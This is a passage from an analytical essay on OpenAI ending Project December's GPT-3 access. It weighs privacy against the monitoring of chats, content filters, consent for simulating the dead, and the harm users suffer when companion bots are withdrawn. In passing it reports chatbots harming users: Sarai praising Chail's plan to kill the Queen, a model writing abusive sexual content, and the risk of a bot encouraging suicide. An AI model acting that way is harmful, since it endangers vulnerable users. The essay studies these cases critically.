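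Greene compared this with Elon Musk taking his hands off the wheel to demonstrate Tesla's Autopilot, even though Tesla's terms told drivers not to. People believe a confident expert over the small print, and some die as a result. A public that thinks GPT-3 is nearly alive will also be more easily misled by firms selling software that supposedly predicts crime or reads character from a face.

Rohrer's argument does not answer this objection, because the people misled are newspaper readers who never agreed to anything. But the objection is somewhat unfair to him. On CodeNewbie he compared the bots to magnetic poetry, said that half the meaning came from the reader, and allowed that it was "probably just a trick". Greene underrated the technology when he likened it to a horse that seems to do arithmetic, but he was right that Rohrer's more excited remarks reached more people than his doubts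 did.

The objection is a weak defence of the shutdown, though. Monitoring Samantha's chats would not have changed what Rohrer said in interviews. Clear labelling is the obvious remedy for a misled public, and Project December's users were not the ones misled.

### AI Dungeon in 2021

OpenAI had dealt with a much worse case a few months earlier, when players of AI Dungeon were producing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* attributes the discovery to a new monitoring system, but Latitude, the game's maker, wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had learned players were publishing such stories and had approached OpenAI on its own initiative. Altman said that "content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one".

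Most people would support a ban on sexual stories about children, which is a problem for Rohrer's argument. Taken strictly, it would protect any such story that an adult wrote and kept private, because no real child took part. Anyone who supports the ban must believe either that these stories endanger real children or that some material is wrong to produce regardless of who sees it. The second belief is the moralism Rohrer complained of. OpenAI has never relaxed this limit, and in November 2026 it released a new detection tool, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

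Enforcing the ban still went badly. OpenAI told Latitude to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. Latitude rushed out its own. The filter flagged innocent stories and automatically banned some players by mistake, and staff read private adventures to stay within OpenAI's rules. Latitude also banned people for offending sentences that the software had written. It had trained its version of the model on unsafe material, and after cleaning that up, it found that OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem.

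Adler's interview helps explain these problems, though he doesn't mention AI Dungeon or Rohrer. When he arrived, OpenAI had rules for particular uses but no content policy, and its filter was "really, really inaccurate". He found that adjusting the filter's confidence threshold for flagging text made it better at catching violations and less disruptive for customers. He described GPT-3 itself as "quite unhinged". OpenAI was therefore asking small developers to control GPT-3 more precisely than it had managed to itself.

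In August 2021 OpenAI and Latitude compromised. When a player's text set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to one of its own models instead of blocking it. Latitude also stopped reading players' stories that month. Players got slower replies but fewer false alarms, and Latitude's own content rules still applied.

Rohrer already had GPT-J connected, so a similar arrangement looks technically possible for Project December. Software would have checked each message and passed anything flagged to GPT-J, though Rohrer might have refused this automatic check too. Switching models would also have done little for a vulnerable user, who would have continued the same conversation with a worse model. The arrangement mainly kept certain text off OpenAI's servers, which makes sense if a supplier is deciding what it will take part in, but very little sense as a way to protect adults from themselves.

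### Simulating the dead

The dead person a griefbot imitates can't be asked for permission, and Jessica Pereira never agreed to become a chatbot. If limiting griefbots protects the dead, it isn't paternalism towards mourners, because paternalism means restricting people for their own good. Some philosophers doubt that the dead can be harmed, but most societies carry out wills and would think it wrong to ignore them. After reading Barbeau's story, some people asked that nobody ever bring them back. A supplier could respect that wish, much as societies respect wills, without banning griefbots for everyone.

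OpenAI's 2023 usage policies instead required a product that simulated another person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", with an exception for historical public figures. A label was enough to simulate someone who had died without consenting. Barbeau's bot would have passed easily, since he had written its description himself. The rule guards against deception but doesn't take the dead person's wishes into account. It also treats a private chat much like a published one.

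From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot is comforting a mourner or making them dependent. Barbeau eventually felt he no longer needed his bot, but Rohrer did not normally read users' chats and could not have known how many others reached that point. Luke Whiting and a friend did see what users wrote to a chatbot they had built for entertainment, and they decided it was unsafe and closed it, according to Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down*. As thousands of messages came in, they had noticed that many users were in distress, some close to homelessness and others expressing thoughts of self-harm, and that a small group talked to the bot incessantly.

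Their bot did not imitate the dead, and some users may have been lonely or desperate before they sought it out. Still, they found suffering among users of a product they had meant to be fun, and Rohrer had first sold his as fun too. Monti et al. (2026) go further in a study of Replika, arguing that such companions can subtly dehumanise their users even when the experience is good. They rely partly on their own use of the app, so their study is better evidence of how this might feel than of how often it happens. Unlike a Replika user, a griefbot user is attached to a real person, and was before the bot existed. This could count for or against a limit, since the bot may help the mourner say what went unsaid or give him a reason to put off accepting the death.

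Rohrer's wife worried about exploiting grief. The mediums he compared himself with charge hundreds of dollars per person and plant people in the lobby, posing as fellow mourners, to collect names and details for the medium to announce on stage. Project December told no such lies, but a seller can also exploit grief by charging a person who can't bear to stop. A mourner watching a bot fade would be very likely to buy another thousand credits, but Rohrer refused to top up dying bots, which happened to rule out that sale.

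## Monitoring private chats and taking a chatbot away

Enforcing rules about what a chatbot may discuss requires a person or software to check conversations for violations. Rohrer disliked OpenAI's content rules, and he called its demand that he monitor his users' chats a gross violation of privacy.

### How private was Project December?

Rohrer told The Register, as quoted by Futurism, that talking to a bot is "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person is involved and nobody can judge you. He conceded that some users had probably made their bots more sexually explicit, but he didn't want to make that his business.

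He was right that a person can type things to Samantha that he would be ashamed to tell a friend. But the text went to Rohrer's server and then to OpenAI's. Because his code sent the conversation again with every message, OpenAI received many of the same lines repeatedly. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard that the company monitored how its testers used GPT-3, but he didn't explain how. Barbeau's seed text included his full name and Jessica Pereira's, so anyone at OpenAI who read it would have known that Barbeau was grieving for Pereira.

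Rohrer could have read it too. Project December asked users for an email address, and it recorded when they created each bot, how often they had talked to it and how much life it had left. It also kept the last stretch of dialogue, about 200 words in Barbeau's case. Rohrer normally didn't read any of this, but users had no way to check, so their privacy depended on his self-restraint.

Still, sending OpenAI text so that its model can answer is different from agreeing to let its staff read that text a month later. Similarly, a telephone company carries every call, but hardly anyone thinks it may therefore record them all.

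### Filters, flags, logs and readers

A filter checks a message or a reply and blocks it if it belongs to a forbidden category. The software needs the text only during the check, so nobody has to read what the user wrote. A reliable filter could have stopped a bot from telling a depressed user to kill himself. Filters do badly when the meaning depends on context, because a fictional villain's threat looks much like a real one. Their mistakes interrupt users who have done nothing wrong, as AI Dungeon's players found.

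An automatic flag adds a note to the user's account, whether or not the software blocks the reply. This helps a company find people who keep rephrasing a forbidden request until it works. But it also gives the company information about a particular person, even if the company saves none of the chat's text. A user who writes horror stories could collect flags quickly.

Stored chat logs don't prevent harm by themselves, but they let someone check whether a flag was a mistake, or what a bot told a user who later came to harm. They can also be used for purposes the user never considered. Mink (2025) reported in *OpenAI's big privacy problem* that a court had ordered OpenAI to retain millions of private chats, including deleted ones, because of a copyright dispute with the New York Times. Sam Altman has acknowledged that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal privilege of those with a doctor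 or lawyer, according to Dazed's *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*.

Advertising is another such purpose. According to Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 on American adults using its Free and Go plans. Ads were personalised by default, and if a user had also turned on ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI used past chats to choose them. Christakis thinks the big providers' promises not to sell users' data are genuine, but notes that the companies can still share it with contractors.

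A person reading the chats can tell fiction from a confession better than software can, and can call the police. But that person can also judge the user, which Rohrer said could not happen in a conversation with a bot.

A company can learn something about its users without reading their chats. Platformer described research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that found most people don't form emotional relationships with ChatGPT. Among the minority who do, heavy use was correlated with loneliness and dependence on the bot. Project December already counted how often each user talked to each bot, so Rohrer could have used the counts to look for heavy users. He could not have told from them which heavy users were in trouble and which were enjoying themselves.

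Rohrer's privacy argument is a strong objection to permanently logging every chat, but it applies much less to a filter that stores nothing. His code already examined every reply to tidy it, and he could have added a check for encouragement of suicide without learning anything more about his users. He could still have argued that such a filter would spoil the fiction, but that is an objection to the content limit, not a privacy objection.

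### OpenAI does its own monitoring

In 2021 OpenAI wanted Rohrer to monitor the chats himself. He would have had to set up the monitoring system, run it and explain it to his customers, for a site that charged $5. After OpenAI stopped registering applications in November 2022, it did the monitoring itself.

This was easier for developers, but it didn't make their users' chats more private. A developer who hated monitoring no longer had to do it for OpenAI, but his only way to refuse it on his users' behalf was to stop using OpenAI's service.

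It also meant that OpenAI might discover a forbidden product only after the public had started using it. In January 2024 the company removed a developer's account over a voice bot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. It reportedly acted because a newspaper article had pointed out that its rules banned political campaigning, according to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken the rules. Delphi, whose platform hosted the bot, said it had mistakenly believed the rules allowed the bot. A review before launch would probably have settled whether the bot was allowed, but every other developer would also have had to wait for a review.

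OpenAI now sorts requests from developers' products by risk. If a product repeatedly sends high-risk requests, the company returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the developer's access to the model. Checks like these don't in principle require a stored transcript, since the software could score the text, delete it and keep only a tally.

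Developers can also attach a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one user, to each request. OpenAI advises them to make it by scrambling the user's email address or account number so that they don't send personal information. OpenAI can then hold back replies to that user while it runs more checks, or block only that user. In 2021 such a system might have let OpenAI block a persistent abuser of Project December without ending the whole site's access to GPT-3.

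But that would depend on how OpenAI chose to use it. The identifiers are optional, and the enforcement that OpenAI describes concerns suspicious biological and chemical requests, which are very different from racist or sexual role-play. The company also can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistake is hard to undo. Scrambling Barbeau's email address would have done little to hide his identity, because his name was in his seed text.

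OpenAI goes further in ChatGPT, its own product. By October 2025, its systems were passing conversations to human reviewers if a user seemed to be planning to hurt somebody else, and a reviewer who saw an imminent threat could report the user to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to users who wrote about hurting themselves by acknowledging their feelings and directing them to help. The company admitted that its safeguards could get worse over long conversations, the kind people have with a companion.

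Jaswant Singh Chail's case shows why a company might want human reviewers. A filter could have stopped the chatbot Sarai from praising his plan to kill the Queen, but only a person who read the chat could have judged whether to warn the police. However, BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* pointed out that OpenAI did not explain in detail how it chose which chats to flag. The company conceded that some requests, such as translating a text, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The same is true of questions about an assassin, which a novelist might ask. Without figures for false alarms, outsiders can't tell how many harmless conversations OpenAI's reviewers read for each real threat they find.

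After one lawsuit, OpenAI announced plans to watch chats more closely. Techdirt blamed the pressure to hold chatbot companies responsible for users' deaths, arguing that legal liability consistently produces "more surveillance, more snitching, and less privacy for everyone". Companies do have an incentive to monitor chats, because one that could have spotted a suicidal user and didn't look will have a hard time in court. But a company can also respond to a lawsuit by changing what its model says, which doesn't require anyone to read the chats.

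Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, has taken the opposite approach with a chatbot called Confer. Its operator doesn't store conversations and can't read them, according to IBTimes UK's *Go Ahead, Tell It Everything*. Marlinspike said chatbots actively invite confession, and compared advertising in them to someone paying your therapist to sell you things. Confer comes much closer than Project December did to the private conversation Rohrer described, but its operator could not have warned anyone if Chail had confided in it.

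### Would Barbeau have to grieve again?

Jessica Pereira's sister Amanda worried about what would happen if a bot like Barbeau's became inaccessible. In an email to the Chronicle, which Nieman Storyboard reprinted, she asked whether a mourner who lost the bot would have to go through the grief "all over again", this time over an AI.

Barbeau probably lost little that he still wanted when OpenAI ended Rohrer's access. He had said a few weeks earlier that he felt no need to use the bot again. He had always known that it would run out, and he had decided not to make another because restarting his simulated fiancée like a video game would "cheapen the whole thing".

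Other people have taken such losses much harder. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, based the companion app on her first such chatbot, which she built from the text messages of a friend who died in a car accident in 2015. In 2023 her company, Luka, removed erotic chat from Replika without warning. One user said "It's hurting like hell", and another compared the change to losing a best friend, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*. Some paying users said they got refunds.

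Luka had limited the content of companions that people already knew, without shutting them down, and some users still felt that their companion was gone. Rohrer's users might have felt the same if he had agreed to OpenAI's terms, since a new filter would have changed how some existing bots replied.

OpenAI drew a similar reaction when it removed GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, from ChatGPT in August 2025. The programmer Simon Willison called it a "surprise deprecation". After an outcry, the company brought the model back for paying users, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February. By then, a Reddit group for people with AI partners had 48,000 members, according to a Guardian article summarised on the link site skybrian. Many complained that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's emotion. MWN Lifestyle reported that users were mourning the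 loss of a relationship.

These reports come from the places where the most attached users gather, so they show that people grieve for chatbots but not how many do or for how long. They are also only indirect evidence about Amanda's question, because Replika and GPT-4o users generally lost an invented companion. A mourner might find losing a griefbot worse, because it revives their grief for the person who died, or easier, because they have known all along that the person is gone.

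### Notice, transcripts and transfer

The easiest thing a supplier can give users is notice. In August 2025 GPT-4o's users had no chance to prepare, but in 2026 they had at least 13 days to save their conversations and say goodbye. A supplier may have a good reason to give less notice if it believes a bot is putting people in danger. But a sudden closure is also likely to hurt the users it worries about most, those who depend on the bot.

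OpenAI had no direct relationship with Project December's customers, so it owed any notice to Rohrer, who in turn owed it to them. Rohrer knew by August 2021 that the site was in danger, so he had at least some time to tell his customers to finish their conversations.

Users also need a way to keep what the bot wrote. Project December had an export button that saved a chat as an image, but people had to remember to use it. Two days after Rohrer announced the site on his forum, a user asked in the same thread whether there was any way to recover a chat with a HAL 9000 bot that had since died, and nobody offered one. Barbeau lost his entire second conversation with the Jessica bot when the site crashed before he could save it.

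A site that protects privacy by keeping no transcripts can't return them to users who want a record. The obvious solution is to save each transcript automatically on the user's own computer, where neither Rohrer nor OpenAI could read it. For a griefbot, keeping the transcripts may matter more than keeping the bot running. Barbeau thought his transcripts had captured something of Jessica's voice, and he wanted other people to know about her.

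It is hard to move a bot to another model without changing its persona, because much of a persona's manner comes from the model. This is why GPT-4o's admirers were unhappy with its successors. A user can take the seed text and the transcript anywhere, and Rohrer could have sent both to GPT-J with little trouble, but keeping a persona as it was requires somebody to keep the old model running.

A company can't reasonably owe that to every user forever. It could publish a retired model instead, as OpenAI had published GPT-2, and let people run it themselves. But then it could no longer stop anyone from misusing the model. A more realistic duty is to hand over all the text, refund unused credits, and tell users that a transferred bot may not sound the same.

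### Bots designed to die

Rohrer had spent a year selling bots that he designed to expire before he complained about losing Samantha. He told CodeNewbie that expiry added an emotional element, since users could talk to a bot about what was happening to it and say goodbye. He therefore can't argue that it is always wrong to take a chatbot away from someone who has grown fond of it.

But his customers knew the terms, and they could start another bot when one expired. OpenAI's decision could end a GPT-3 bot at any point before it expired and prevented users from making new ones with the same model. Even Rohrer's "kill" command, which came with a refund and a last line, was kinder than a lost connection.

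Most of Rohrer's public anger was about what he saw as OpenAI's lack of curiosity and its destruction of developers' work. The short life of his bots doesn't affect those complaints, but it weakens his talk of Samantha's "death sentence", because Samantha bots had been expiring since the site opened.
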